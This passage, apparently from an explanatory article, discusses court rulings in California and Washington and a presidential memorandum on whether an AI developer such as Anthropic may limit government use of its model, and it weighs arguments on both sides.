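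Neither ruling settles the general question of whether a supplier may limit how its product is used. The California case was decided on retaliation, and the Washington case on what counts as a supply-chain risk. But Trump's June memorandum requires agencies to ensure that no company can prevent the use of an AI system their people depend on. Defenders of that policy can point out that voters can remove a president but not a company's management. Defenders of supplier limits can reply that the developer knows its model's weaknesses, and that government rules often depend on how words like "appropriate" are interpreted. Anthropic's two limits would not have affected the tablet or the watch officer's report, because neither involves an autonomous weapon or domestic surveillance.
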